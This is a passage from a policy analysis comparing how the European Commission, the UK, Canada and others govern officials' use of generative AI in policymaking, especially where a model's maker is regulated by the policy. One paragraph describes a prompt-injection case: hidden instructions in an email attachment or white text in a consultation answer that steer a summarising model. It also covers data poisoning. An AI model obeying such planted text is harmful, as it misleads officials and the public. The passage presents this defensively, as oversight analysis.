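People have had to ask the Commission what limits apply to GPT@EC. In one access request, *GPT@EC* (2025), Gennet asked for any internal guidelines on the tool's use. The Commission released a user manual, contracts, a survey presentation and many guides to writing prompts, including "7 Ingredients for a good prompt". None of the released documents is titled as a policy on which tasks staff may use the tool for, though the manual may well set limits.

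### Checking a consultation summary

Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into the Commission's use of AI in March 2024. One of the three systems she asked about was a planned tool for analysing public feedback on EU laws and policies. The Commission replied in July 2024 that the tool could handle hundreds of thousands of contributions in any of the EU's 24 official languages. It would filter them by topic, extract key phrases, gauge how respondents felt, and summarise and translate what they wrote.

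The Commission promised that nobody would use the output without a human check. Staff would review the contributions the tool had filtered and compare them with the originals. This would catch a bad translation, but it might miss relevant contributions that the tool had left out. If an official filters for "incident reporting" and the tool returns 600 answers, all 600 may be accurate while another 50 relevant ones are filed under "general concerns about transparency". The official would have to search the rest of the contributions to find them. Staff could do this because they would have access to all the original data, but the Commission did not commit them to it in its reply.

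The Commission also had no standard way of verifying AI output in July 2024. Each tool's owner inside the Commission was responsible for defining one, although guidelines were in preparation. The Commission undertook to reduce bias in the sense of discrimination on grounds such as nationality, gender, race and age, so the commitment does not cover a summary that favours AI developers.

O'Reilly also asked how the Commission would deal with possible attempts to manipulate the apparent level of support for a policy. The Commission answered that its tool would help detect such attempts by spotting suspicious patterns, such as an unusual number of similar answers. The Commission considered manipulation by respondents, but not whether the tool itself might distort the apparent level of support.

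In the December 2024 *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative*, European Ombudsman O'Reilly doubted that human oversight could fully deal with AI's influence. Staff cannot be expected to repeat all of a system's reasoning, because that would use up the time it saved. O'Reilly still wanted staff to verify the system's proposals meaningfully, and wanted the Commission's procedures to encourage them to depart from those proposals.

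### Law-making and the AI Act's high-risk list

The AI Act applies to EU institutions as well as companies, and in 2024 the Commission pledged to follow the Act's approach early. Most of the Act's detailed requirements, such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to "high-risk" systems. A public body's system can be high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Unlike the list in M-25-21, this list is exhaustive, so large effects alone do not make an unlisted use high-risk.

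The list covers areas such as education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement, migration, the courts and elections. It does not include drafting laws or analysing consultations, although an AI tool that helps a judge apply a law can be high-risk. The entry on democratic processes concerns elections and voting rather than the work of officials.

Even if the list included law-making, many tools might still be exempt. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a "preparatory task" and does not materially influence a decision. A ministry or supplier could describe a consultation summary as preparatory. Whether that is right depends on how much the summary shapes the decision. The system's developer and user make the initial assessment themselves. O'Reilly also noted that the high-risk requirements would in principle apply to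 the EU administration's systems only from 2030.

People can have more rights when a use of AI is on the high-risk list, as recruitment is. The EU's recruitment office uses a tool built on Anthropic's models to score and rank applicants, according to *AI in EU Civil Service* (2026), a presentation by the staff union USF. The scores are not binding, and candidates have a legal right to ask for a human review. If software misfiled someone's answer to a consultation, that person would probably never find out, and would have no comparable right under the high-risk rules.

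Since August 2026, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the Act have required organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's promise of human review would therefore tend to remove the duty.

General EU law may set a firmer limit. The EU's Court of Justice has held that EU institutions can delegate only clearly defined powers whose use they can strictly review, and that they cannot delegate policy choices. O'Reilly suggested that institutions should consider what this means for AI systems that support policymaking. If the Commission let a model choose between a three-day and a thirty-day deadline for incident reports, there would be a strong objection that it had delegated a policy choice. The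 objection would be much weaker if an official chose the deadline after reading a model's comparison of the two, even if the comparison determined the official's choice. The case O'Reilly cited was not about AI, so it is uncertain which uses of AI a court would prohibit.

### A ChatGPT link in a Commission reply

In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used generative AI in public documents. Its evidence was at least one link from ChatGPT in the Commission's response to an access-to-documents request, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. Kris Shrishak of the ICCL argued that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in a public document, and name the tool, even if staff have checked the output.

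A Commission spokesperson replied that staff had clear guidelines and their own GPT tool, and that there was always human oversight. The reply does not explain the link, which came from ChatGPT rather than the in-house tool.

The link is modest evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to find a source, which the 2023 guidelines allow if the question contains no confidential information. It does not show that ChatGPT wrote the response. Copying the link directly into the response might still breach Rule 4, if a link counts as "output" and a reply to one person counts as a public document. The ICCL also wants more than the Commission requires. The 2023 guidelines restrict copying but do not require staff to disclose that they used AI, so readers have to rely on accidental traces to detect it.

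The complaint's outcome is unclear. In spring 2026, The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* described three continuing AI inquiries by the Ombudsman, none of them into this complaint. The inquiries concerned the Commission's development of AI standards, the use of AI by outside experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code of practice.

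### A regulator that uses the models it regulates

GPT@EC is the Commission's own tool, but some of the models behind it are made by others. The European Ombudsman's data protection record for its pilot of the tool, *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office*, listed a Microsoft cloud service that supplies OpenAI's models. The Commission supervises OpenAI and other companies under the AI Act. Fines under the Act range from 7.5 million euros or 1.5% of turnover to 35 million euros or more, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

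According to the Reuters article, the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 to help the makers of the riskiest models comply with the Act, partly in response to complaints about the regulatory burden. There is no evidence that staff used a model to write them. But the Commission promotes GPT@EC for tasks like drafting such a text and summarising companies' complaints.

The conflict is greatest when a case concerns one company. Suppose OpenAI sends the Commission 300 pages explaining why it did not report an incident, and an official asks GPT@EC for a summary. If GPT@EC passes the request to an OpenAI model, OpenAI's own product is summarising OpenAI's defence. The official could easily avoid this by picking a model from a different maker, since GPT@EC gives staff access to several models, including open-source ones. The Commission's announcement describes the models as suitable for different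 tasks and levels of sensitivity, but does not mention choosing a model according to who made it.

Switching models helps less with rules that apply to many developers. A duty to report incidents, for example, would affect every large developer, so all of them would have a stake in the outcome. A model from a university or public body might avoid this commercial interest, but its training text could still have biased it about AI.

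The same parts of the Commission often work on both regulating AI and governing staff use of it. The digital policy department works on implementing the AI Act and is a core member of the steering group that drafts the internal guidelines. The Commission's research centre provides technical research for the Act and, according to USF, is also developing a system of cooperating AI agents to support GPT@EC. These overlaps give the people who write the staff rules access to good advice about models. Under the 2024 communication, support for staff who use AI should also involve close liaison with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act. Like the information-sharing duty in M-24-10, this gives staff access to expertise but no instructions for cases where a model's maker has an interest in their work.

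The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, supervises the Commission's own use of AI under the Act. Its November 2025 guidance on managing AI risks, EDPS (2025), covers compliance with data protection principles. Checking that compliance would not reveal whether a summary favours AI companies unless personal data were involved.

The European Parliament is in a similar position, since it votes on AI laws and is building a platform that gives its members access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*).

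### The four questions

The Commission's rules cover policy work. The 2023 guidelines mention briefings and consultations, and the 2024 communication extends to impact assessments and legislative negotiations. However, the requirements are strictest for public chatbots. For the systems that can process the most sensitive drafts, they depend on each tool's owner.

Neither document treats policy about AI differently from other policy. Neither has an exclusion like the one in OMB's memoranda, so there is no basis for arguing that work on AI regulation falls outside the rules.

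The provision closest to addressing the model maker's interests is the 2023 warning about deliberate bias. An alert official might read it and wonder whom a biased answer would benefit, but it contains no instruction to find out who made the model or whether that company has a stake in the policy.

Disclosure is the weakest part of the rules. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it would inform people who interact directly with an AI system. It also said that if the consultation tool went into full use, it would decide whether and how to tell the public. The 2023 guidelines do not require an official to tell a commissioner that a briefing began as a chatbot's answer.

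## The text of the rules: the United Kingdom, Canada and other governments

The British and Canadian governments publish more of their rules than the European Commission does. The British government publishes its AI Playbook and records of the tools that departments use. In Canada, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets management rules for federal departments, has a directive on automated decisions and a guide on generative AI. Both governments have also stated in writing how their rules apply to tools that support policymaking, whereas OMB left each agency to work that out.

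### The Playbook and the Hub

The UK Government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles and explains them in chapters on building and buying AI, ethics, law, data protection and security. Much of the advice is for teams that develop or buy a system, but some applies to any official who uses a chatbot.

It is unclear how much authority the Playbook still has, because the AI Knowledge Hub, a website that the government launched in May 2025, supersedes it, according to the minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. The Hub's editors write there that they are "not a comprehensive source of AI policy" and mainly aim to share what works in practice. The Hub's one-page version of the ten principles refers readers to the Playbook's posters, and the Government Digital Service also refers its own analysts to the Playbook in *Using AI*.

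Most likely, the ten principles are current and the Playbook remains the fullest explanation of them. But an official who read only the one-page version would miss the Playbook's warning about advice to ministers.

### Human control over policy advice

Under the short version of the principles on the AI Knowledge Hub, humans "must validate all high-risk decisions influenced by AI". The word "influenced" makes this broader than OMB's test. An American agency can argue that a summary of comments was only one of several bases for its decision, and therefore not a principal one. A British ministry could not use that argument, because a summary that the minister relied on has influenced the decision.

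A British ministry consulting on the invented rule that would make AI developers report serious incidents would have more room to argue about whether its decision is "high-risk". The Playbook associates the term with harm to someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to the environment. Giving developers thirty days to report instead of three could endanger hospital patients, so the decision might qualify. But the Playbook's examples are mostly services that affect people one at a time, such as health and social care, and an official could honestly conclude that setting a reporting deadline is a different sort of decision.

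It is also unclear what would count as validating it. A minister who reads the summary and signs the proposal has approved the decision without checking whether the summary is right. The Playbook's chapter on data protection sets a stricter standard. Human input has to be "meaningful", and the amount depends on the complexity of the output, its possible impact and the expertise the task needs. But that passage explains a legal limit on automated decisions with legal or similarly significant consequences for individuals.

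The Playbook addresses policy work most directly in a passage about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It describes a "significant indirect risk" if officials use generative AI as a primary source when "advising ministers or informing policy decisions". It recommends training staff not to trust the output uncritically or rely on it exclusively.

This helps against invented facts, but much less against a slant. An official could confirm every sentence in a summary of the 4,000 answers and still pass on a document whose emphasis favours the developers. The advice not to rely exclusively on a model is also hard to follow here, because the summary is the only source on what the public said for anyone who does not open the original answers.

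The Government Analysis Function is the network of analysts across British departments. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub* makes them personally responsible for validating what AI produces, for assessing risks such as bias, and for "the professional judgement that ultimately shapes advice to ministers". An analyst who signs off a slanted AI summary would be answerable for it, which is a reason to read the original documents.

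The UK Government gives much more specific advice about outsiders who try to manipulate a model. The Playbook describes an attack in which somebody hides an instruction in an email attachment, and a model summarising the emails follows it. Similarly, a respondent to a consultation could add a line in white text telling the model to describe the proposal as widely opposed. The Playbook recommends filtering the model's inputs and outputs, logging all prompts and auditing the logs. The logs would also help someone find out later how an official had worded a request, which the American guidance on records does not guarantee.

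The Playbook also anticipates large volumes of AI-written correspondence. It lists procurement, recruitment, freedom of information requests and claims as the areas of particular concern, but does not mention consultations there.

### Telling the reader

Britain once had a stricter disclosure rule than it has now. The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, replaced in January 2024, told staff to cite the tool in a footnote whenever they used its output word for word or with minor changes. The footnote had to include the tool's web address and any sources the official had fed into it. A minister reading a briefing on AI incidents would have known which company's tool the official had used, and could have asked whether that company would have to report incidents.

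The same guidance ruled out using public chatbots to write a paper on a change of policy, because the prompt would reveal what the government intended. Like the Commission's first rule, this protected confidentiality and, as a side effect, kept some models out of policy papers. The concern about confidentiality was no reason to exclude a tool that the government hosted itself.

Instead of the footnote, the Playbook recommends that officials "clearly signpost when AI has been used to create content", but it does not require them to name the tool. Taken literally, the recommendation covers ministerial briefings. However, it appears in a section about openness towards the public, so a careful official could conclude that a briefing to a minister does not need to be marked.

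GDS goes a little further with its own analysts, who should mention which tasks they completed with AI so that others know how they did the work and can possibly repeat it. That reason fits consultation analysis well, because a colleague who knows that one company's model sorted the 4,000 answers can run them through another company's model and compare the results.

### What the recording standard covers

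Britain's public register rests on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets two tests, and a tool needs a published record if it meets either one:

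- It has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect. A tool that "meaningfully assists" the process is enough.
- It interacts directly with the general public.

The policy explicitly applies these tests to consultation analysis. Its examples of tools that need a record include one that summarises text from the public for officials who will make decisions, and the case it gives is a summary of consultation submissions "which could later inform policy or legislation". A British department therefore cannot leave such a tool off the register just because officials make the final decision. Departments must publish a record from the pilot stage onwards. Consult, the government's own tool for this work, is in limited testing before a wider rollout planned for 2027, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, so the requirement should already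 apply to it.

The requirement mostly excludes other policy tools. The policy is meant for operational decisions about particular people, organisations or groups, not for an "analytical model supporting broad government policy-making". In the invented case, the ministry would have to publish a record of the tool that summarised the answers, but probably not of a model that estimated what the reporting duty would cost the industry. The estimate could easily affect the deadline more than the summary does.

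The policy also excludes individual officials' everyday use of a chatbot. Its example is a civil servant who uses Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings. If the civil servant instead pasted 4,000 consultation answers into Copilot, the better reading is that the department should publish a record, although the software is the same and the use is just as informal, which suggests otherwise. The policy exempts meeting summaries because they involve no significant decision and no direct interaction with the public, and neither reason holds for a consultation. It also stresses that the context of use matters. However, outsiders would have no way of noticing if the department did not publish a record.

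The records contain only part of what a suspicious reader would want. A department publishes one record for each tool, not for each use, so the same record could cover a consultation on fishing quotas and one on AI. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), which explains how to complete a record, calls for a couple of sentences on the department's relationship with any outside supplier, meaning who built or sold the tool. The template's guidance on ownership does not tell departments to record whether the supplier has a stake in the policies the tool will be used on.

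If a department builds its own tool on a company's model, the tool may have no outside supplier to describe. The model's name would then belong with the technical details, and the scope policy gives departments flexibility over how much of those they publish. The UK Government still discourages departments from using commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold information. It argues that suppliers who want to sell tools for processes that affect the public should be comfortable with this degree of openness.

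The recording standard does not cover lawmakers. It is compulsory for ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and for other central bodies that serve or routinely deal with the public, but Parliament is none of these. If a member of Parliament asked a chatbot to draft an amendment exempting small developers from the incident rule, the standard would not require anyone to publish a record, even though the amendment might change the law more than a ministry's summary would.

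### Consultation principles from before ChatGPT

The British government's separate principles for running consultations, *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018), do not mention AI and came out more than four years before ChatGPT. The closest reference is a suggestion that departments consider "using new digital tools" for informal consultation, which covers how departments gather views but not how they read them. The UK Government's web page for the principles, *Consultation principles* (2012), records no update after March 2018.

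Two of the existing principles are still relevant to AI summaries. Departments should take the responses into account, and they should explain what responses they received and how these informed the policy. A department that relied on a badly slanted summary would fail at both, perhaps without knowing it. Departments do not have to tell respondents that a model summarised their answers, and the principles have no legal force.

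The principles also advise departments to talk to "key interested parties" beforehand if a consultation overlaps with a holiday. An AI developer would be an interested party in a consultation on AI incidents, but the principles don't cover what to do if that developer's model then sorts everyone's answers.

UK guidance on consultations may soon change. In September 2026, ministers told departments to stop running unnecessary consultations and promised practical new guidance on public participation for the autumn, according to the UK Government's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*. The press release mentions AI once, saying that the government used it to find around 7,000 legal duties to consult.

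That search is a case of AI contributing to a policy about how policy is made. When a member of Parliament asked what human oversight would apply, Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Public Consultation*, replied that AI tools were identifying the duties and that decisions remained with ministers. The results of a statute search are easier to check than a summary of opinions, because a lawyer can look up each duty, though a duty the tool missed would be harder to spot. Neither the press release nor the answer mentions a duty to consult about AI.

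### The maker's interest in the British rules

The UK Government comes closest to addressing models that favour their makers in the Playbook's passage on data poisoning, an attack in which someone tampers with a model's training data. The Playbook warns that poisoned models "could push people to particular products", and an official who took this seriously would already be looking for commercial bias. But the Playbook attributes the tampering to a hacker, and the government advises care with third-party models, especially specialised ones that someone has modified. It does not consider that the original developer might benefit from a slant, or that the slant might have arisen by accident.

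The precautions would work just as well against an accidental slant. The Playbook recommends comparing a model's outputs with known good answers and testing them systematically for bias. A department could extend these tests to check whether the outputs favour the model's maker. The Playbook, however, describes bias as the unfair treatment of social groups.

Another clause could cover favouritism. The Playbook repeats a principle from the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, that AI systems should not "create unfair market outcomes". A lawyer could argue that the outcome would be unfair in this sense if a model's summary led ministers to set a reporting threshold that exempted the model's maker but not the maker's competitors. The same section includes an instruction to officials to comply with competition law, though most of it is about discrimination between people.

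Like OMB's memoranda, the Playbook advises AI buyers to avoid vendor lock-in. It also tells them to make clear that they need to understand the supplier's approach to AI. These clauses protect the government as a customer.

The Playbook does mention comparing models from different makers. It says that platforms run by Amazon and IBM let a department host several models and "compare their performance", meaning how well they do the job. It presents this as a feature of the platforms and does not recommend it as a check on bias. A department that already has such a platform could still, with little extra effort, run the 4,000 answers through two companies' models and send the answers on which they disagreed to a person. The comparison would miss any bias that both models shared because of their training text.

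The Playbook's acknowledgements list Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft as industry contributors, alongside many departments and several universities. All four companies sell AI products, and the Playbook mentions products from each. The acknowledgements do not specify what each company contributed, and their involvement does not show that any of them softened the text, but they had a commercial interest in how freely officials could use AI. The government disclosed the companies' involvement to readers, but the Playbook does not ask officials to make the same disclosure to a minister about the maker of a model that helped with a briefing.

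The closest any British rule comes to treating policy about AI differently is a sentence in the AI Knowledge Hub's short principles: "Consider the implications of AI when drafting new policies." This is probably about an organisation's internal policies, since it follows advice on using the principles alongside existing governance, security and data rules. Even if it also applies to officials who write AI policy, it covers only how AI will affect a policy, not AI's role in writing one.

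The UK rules have no special clause, although the government has the expertise to write one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a directorate for AI policy, published the Playbook, answers queries about the recording standard and runs the team that built Consult. As at the Commission, the officials who write rules for AI companies work in the same organisation as those who write rules for staff, so they could easily discuss the problem.

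### Canada's directive and decisions about individuals

Canada's main binding rule on government AI, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, is older than ChatGPT. It took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Departments use an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to work out what risks a system poses and how to manage them.

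The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when a system fully or partly automates an "administrative decision". Broadly, this is an official's use of a legal power to decide something for a particular person or organisation, such as whether to grant a permit or pay a benefit. The directive's aims accordingly include reducing risks to "clients", the people and organisations that a department serves, and ensuring that decisions follow procedural fairness and due process. Procedural fairness usually means that the person affected can learn the reasons for a decision and contest it.

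A consultation summary does not fit this model. If a Canadian department used AI to summarise 4,000 answers about incident reporting, the minister would be choosing a rule for a whole industry, not deciding an individual client's case. A respondent whose answer the AI misfiled would lose some influence over that choice but would have no decision to appeal. Drafting is even further from the directive's purpose, because a draft rule applies to no one until a minister or Parliament adopts it.

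The words "partly automate" leave some overlap. Suppose a company applies for a licence to run a data centre, and an official has a model summarise the neighbours' objections before deciding. Because that decision concerns a particular applicant, the summary might bring the system within the directive. The same software could fall outside it when summarising objections to a national policy on data centres, even though that policy would affect far more people.

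The Canadian government recognises this gap. In a 2024 edition of its guide to the directive's scope, it suggests that departments "consider voluntary compliance" for AI systems outside the directive, "such as those supporting policy decisions". British departments can also voluntarily publish a record for a tool outside the compulsory scheme, but the British policy does not single out policy support as a case where this would be worthwhile.

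If a department complied voluntarily, it would have to write down in an impact assessment what the tool does and what might go wrong before anyone relied on it. Canada also arranges peer reviews of automated decision systems, and an outside reviewer might well notice that the model's maker was one of the companies facing the new rule. The parts of the directive that give rights to an affected client would be harder to apply, because the department would have to decide whether the client was each respondent, the public, or the minister who received the summary.

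The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* notes that requirements on security, privacy and information management still apply even if a department does not volunteer. These requirements would protect the respondents' personal details, but they are not designed to detect a summary that favours AI developers.

The Canadian government has extended the directive before. Its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes changes that brought internal government services under the directive, such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. All of these involve decisions about individuals. Extending the directive to policy support would be a bigger step, because the government would need to replace the idea of an affected client with something else.

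### Canada's guide, and a tip sheet that Copilot edited

Policy drafting that falls outside the directive can still come under the Treasury Board's softer guidance. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* covers federal institutions' use of generative AI tools in general, while the directive is limited to administrative decisions. The guide advises institutions to use the tools only where they can manage the risks effectively. The 2024 edition adds that institutions should judge the tools on their potential "to help employees, not replace them".

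The guide recommends that institutions consult groups including lawyers, privacy and security experts, and staff unions before they offer a tool to the public or use one for purposes such as delivering services. A chatbot that answers questions about pensions would clearly call for this consultation. But an official who asks a model for three options on AI incident reporting is not delivering a service, and so might never consult any of these groups.

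The directive and the guide are both still in use. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit*, from 2026, tells departments to become familiar with both before they adopt AI. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, an index of federal guidance, also lists a public register of the AI systems in use and advice on disclosing the use of AI.

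The Government of Canada's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work* is a tip sheet for public servants. It tells them to register for AI tools with a work email address and not to process clients' cases on a public tool. It also carries a notice that the government used Microsoft's Copilot in editing it, which makes it a small example of an AI tool helping to shape advice on the use of such tools.

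There is no sign that this changed the advice. Copilot may only have shortened sentences to fit the page, and the tips are what one would expect a cautious human to write. The notice names the product, which is more than the British Playbook requires, so readers can see at once who made it. But they would need the version from before the edit to find out what Copilot changed.

### Scotland, Australia, Ireland and Japan

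The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI*, part of a manual for teams that run public services, is similar to the Playbook's principles but shorter. It keeps people responsible for decisions and calls for meaningful human review where AI "could affect individuals or public services". This is wider than Canada's directive, because an effect on a service is enough to call for review, even without a decision about a particular person. Under the principles, teams should also consider whether a system could introduce bias. But they are written for services, so they fit a tool that sorts housing applications better than one that helps write a housing bill.

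Australia links disclosure to policy most clearly, because its Department of Finance bases the duty to disclose on how much the AI influenced the policy. The British recording standard starts with the type of tool. Under the Australian wording, staff would have to disclose a model's cost estimate for the incident rule if it changed the deadline, while Britain would probably not require a record of it. But the Australian guideline exempts routine work, which removes much of this advantage, and it binds only one department.

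Irish departments ban the use of AI to draft answers to members of parliament, while Japan's Digital Agency allows it. The Irish ban would cover a minister's answer about AI regulation, but only because it covers every answer, whatever the subject. It would not stop an official from using AI to work on the policy the question was about.

### The four questions compared

The table compares these rules with those of the United States and the European Commission. "Not established" means that the clauses described above do not settle the question.

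| Government | Does the rule cover policy work? | Does it treat policy about AI differently? | Does it address the model maker's interest? | Does it require a record or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, but the strictest safeguards apply only to high-impact AI | It excludes agencies' regulation of outside AI, though probably not the tools they write it with | Only as a seller, through terms on lock-in and on ideological bias | Public inventory of tools; no notice to the reader of a briefing |
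| European Commission | Yes, with the most detailed limits on public chatbots | No | A warning about deliberate bias, with no instruction to check who benefits | Internal register; no duty to tell the reader of a briefing |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No; staff should consider AI's implications when drafting policies | A warning about tampered models that promote products, and advice on lock-in | Public record for a consultation tool; advice to signpost AI content |
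| Canada | The guide does; the directive does not, but departments may comply voluntarily | The advice on voluntary compliance applies to policy on any subject | Not established | Public register, and separate guidance on disclosure |
| Australia (Department of Finance) | Yes | Not established | Not established | Disclosure if AI content significantly influences policy, except for routine work that staff approve |

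## Conflict-of-interest rules and what AI developers promise

The American, European and British rules on staff use of generative AI do not direct officials to check whether a model's developer would benefit from the policy the model helps write. Public law has addressed such conflicts of interest among human advisers for decades.

### Officials with a stake

In the United States, executive branch employees can commit a crime by advising on a matter in which they have a financial stake. The Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994) explains that they may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that will affect their own finances, or those of certain people with whom they have outside ties. Taking part includes giving advice or a recommendation, under the U.S. Code's *§ 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, so an employee can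 break the law without making the final decision on the matter.

A regulation can be a "particular matter" if it affects a small, identifiable group such as one industry. The hypothetical rule on AI incident reports would probably qualify, because few companies would have to file them. An agency economist with a large shareholding in one of those companies could not advise on whether the filing deadline should be three days or thirty, unless a waiver or exemption applied. But the statute would not apply if the economist owned no shares and asked that company's model for the advice, because the model is not an officer or employee and the company's profits do not count as the economist's own financial interest.

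Britain's Civil Service Code, which is part of civil servants' terms of employment, requires them to put public duties above personal interests, base advice to ministers on evidence, and present the facts and options accurately. The duty of accuracy is more useful here because it applies even if the official has nothing to gain. An official who knowingly passed on a model's slanted summary would breach it, though one who failed to notice the slant might have a defence. The code places no duty on the company that made the model.

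Article 11a of the EU Staff Regulations bars officials from dealing with a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence, particularly a family or financial one. They must report the conflict, and the institution can then reassign the work. Officials also may not keep such an interest in a company that their institution supervises or does business with. A Commission official who works on the AI Act could therefore not keep a large stake in OpenAI, but Article 11a does not stop that official from using an OpenAI model to summarise OpenAI's defence.

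Each of these rules applies to a person who has an interest, and the usual remedy is for that person to step aside. An official could do something similar with a model by switching to one from a different developer, but none of the three rules requires it.

### Contractors with a stake

The American rules on organisational conflicts of interest come closer to the problem, because they apply to companies. They make up subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, which the Trump administration began to overhaul in 2025. The overhaul rewrote much of the surrounding text on contractors' qualifications, but a word-by-word comparison by a law firm, Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), shows that most changes to the conflict rules are small, such as "must" in place of "shall".

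The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026) has required military purchasing staff to use the overhauled text since 17 February 2026. *Subpart 9.5* (2026) shows that the older text was still in the official code in March. The result for a contractor would be nearly the same under either text.

Under both versions, the contracting officer, who handles the purchase for the agency, must look for potential conflicts as early as possible and deal with significant ones before awarding the contract. This often means restricting the company's other work for a fixed period. The agency's head can waive the rules if applying them would be against the government's interest. The rules are meant to keep contractors out of conflicting roles that might bias their judgement and to prevent unfair advantages over competitors.

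Lawyers sort these conflicts into three types, which subpart 9.5 implies but does not name. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* traces them to a 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts. One is unequal access to information, where a company learns something through government work that its competitors cannot. It matters less for AI-written policy than the other types do:

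- Biased ground rules: a company helps set the terms of a competition that it could then enter. If a company writes the full specifications for equipment the government will buy, it could favour its own products, so it generally has to stay out of the competition for a reasonable time.
- Impaired objectivity: a company's other interests could distort the advice or evaluation it gives the government. A company may not evaluate its own offer, for example, without safeguards to keep the evaluation objective.

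In one of the FAR's examples, Contractor X helps an agency process licence applications from the industry the agency regulates. Contractor X should not consult for any of the applicants during that work or for a reasonable period afterwards.

Congress ordered clearer definitions of conflicts of interest in December 2022, after an outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. The FAR Council, which writes federal contracting rules, published a proposal in the Federal Register in January 2025. But the 2025 overhaul of those rules did not adopt it, and the council plans to issue a policy later, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. In July 2026 Senator Ernst's office was still asking, in *Letter to OFPP*, which steps remained before a final rule.

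### Would the contractor rules reach a model's maker?

Suppose the agency writing the incident-reporting rule hired an AI company's policy staff to summarise the 4,000 comments, and the rule would require that company to file reports. This would be a clear case of impaired objectivity. It would be worse than the FAR's licensing example, in which contractor X might advise the applicants, because here the contractor would itself be regulated. The contracting officer would have to deal with the conflict or seek a waiver.

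If the agency buys the company's model and an official uses it to write the summary, it is reasonable to argue that the conflict rules still apply. They cover every kind of purchase, and the FAR states that conflicts can arise in situations it does not describe. The company's training choices affect the summary, and the government needs unbiased advice as much as before.

The argument against applying conflict-of-interest rules is stronger for an ordinary office chatbot. The company has sold software, and an official decides what to ask it and how to use the answer. The rules are meant to protect the contractor's judgement from bias, but the company's staff might never learn that a given answer exists. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) lists management support, consulting, technical evaluation and engineering direction as the types of contract in which conflicts are most likely. A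 software licence doesn't resemble any of these, although what officials do with the software might.

Another obstacle is that the contracting officer has to identify the conflict before the award. At that point the agency may be buying a general assistant for 10,000 employees, and nobody knows that one of them will use it to work on an AI rule two years later. Officers are also supposed to avoid burdensome information requirements and excessive documentation, which gives them a reason not to ask every software vendor which future regulations might affect its business.

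The case for applying the rules would be much stronger if the agency bought a tool specifically to analyse comments on AI regulation. The conflict would then be obvious from the contract, and the officer could choose another supplier or require safeguards.

"Biased ground rules" does not fit the incident-reporting rule well, because the term applies to competitions for government contracts. A reporting threshold that exempted the model's maker would give that company an advantage in the market, but the agency would not be buying anything. The term would fit better if an official asked a model to write the specifications for the agency's next AI contract, and the model listed features that only its maker's products had. Even then, the maker could argue that the agency wrote the specifications itself and used the model as a tool. The FAR also lets companies that represent their industry help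 with specifications and still supply the product, provided officials supervise and control the work. An official who prompts a model and edits its output could claim to have met that condition.

The January 2025 proposal might make it harder to apply the rules to AI models. It has an exception for commercial products and would not apply to subcontracts for commercial products or services, according to JD Supra's *Better Late Than Never*. An agency that bought a standard AI product could invoke the exception, although an online subscription might count as a service instead. If a consulting firm held the main contract and supplied the model, the rules might not cover the model's maker, because it would be a subcontractor. Under the proposal, an allegation that a contractor could theoretically act in bad faith would not establish a conflict, according to *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp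 of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. Anyone objecting to a model would therefore need more than suspicion of its maker, perhaps a test showing that the model's answers favoured that maker.

The usual remedy, barring the company from a later contract, would not help much either, because the weaker incident-reporting rule that its model had helped to write would still be in effect.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

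AI companies also try to influence how governments regulate them. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been pitching to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

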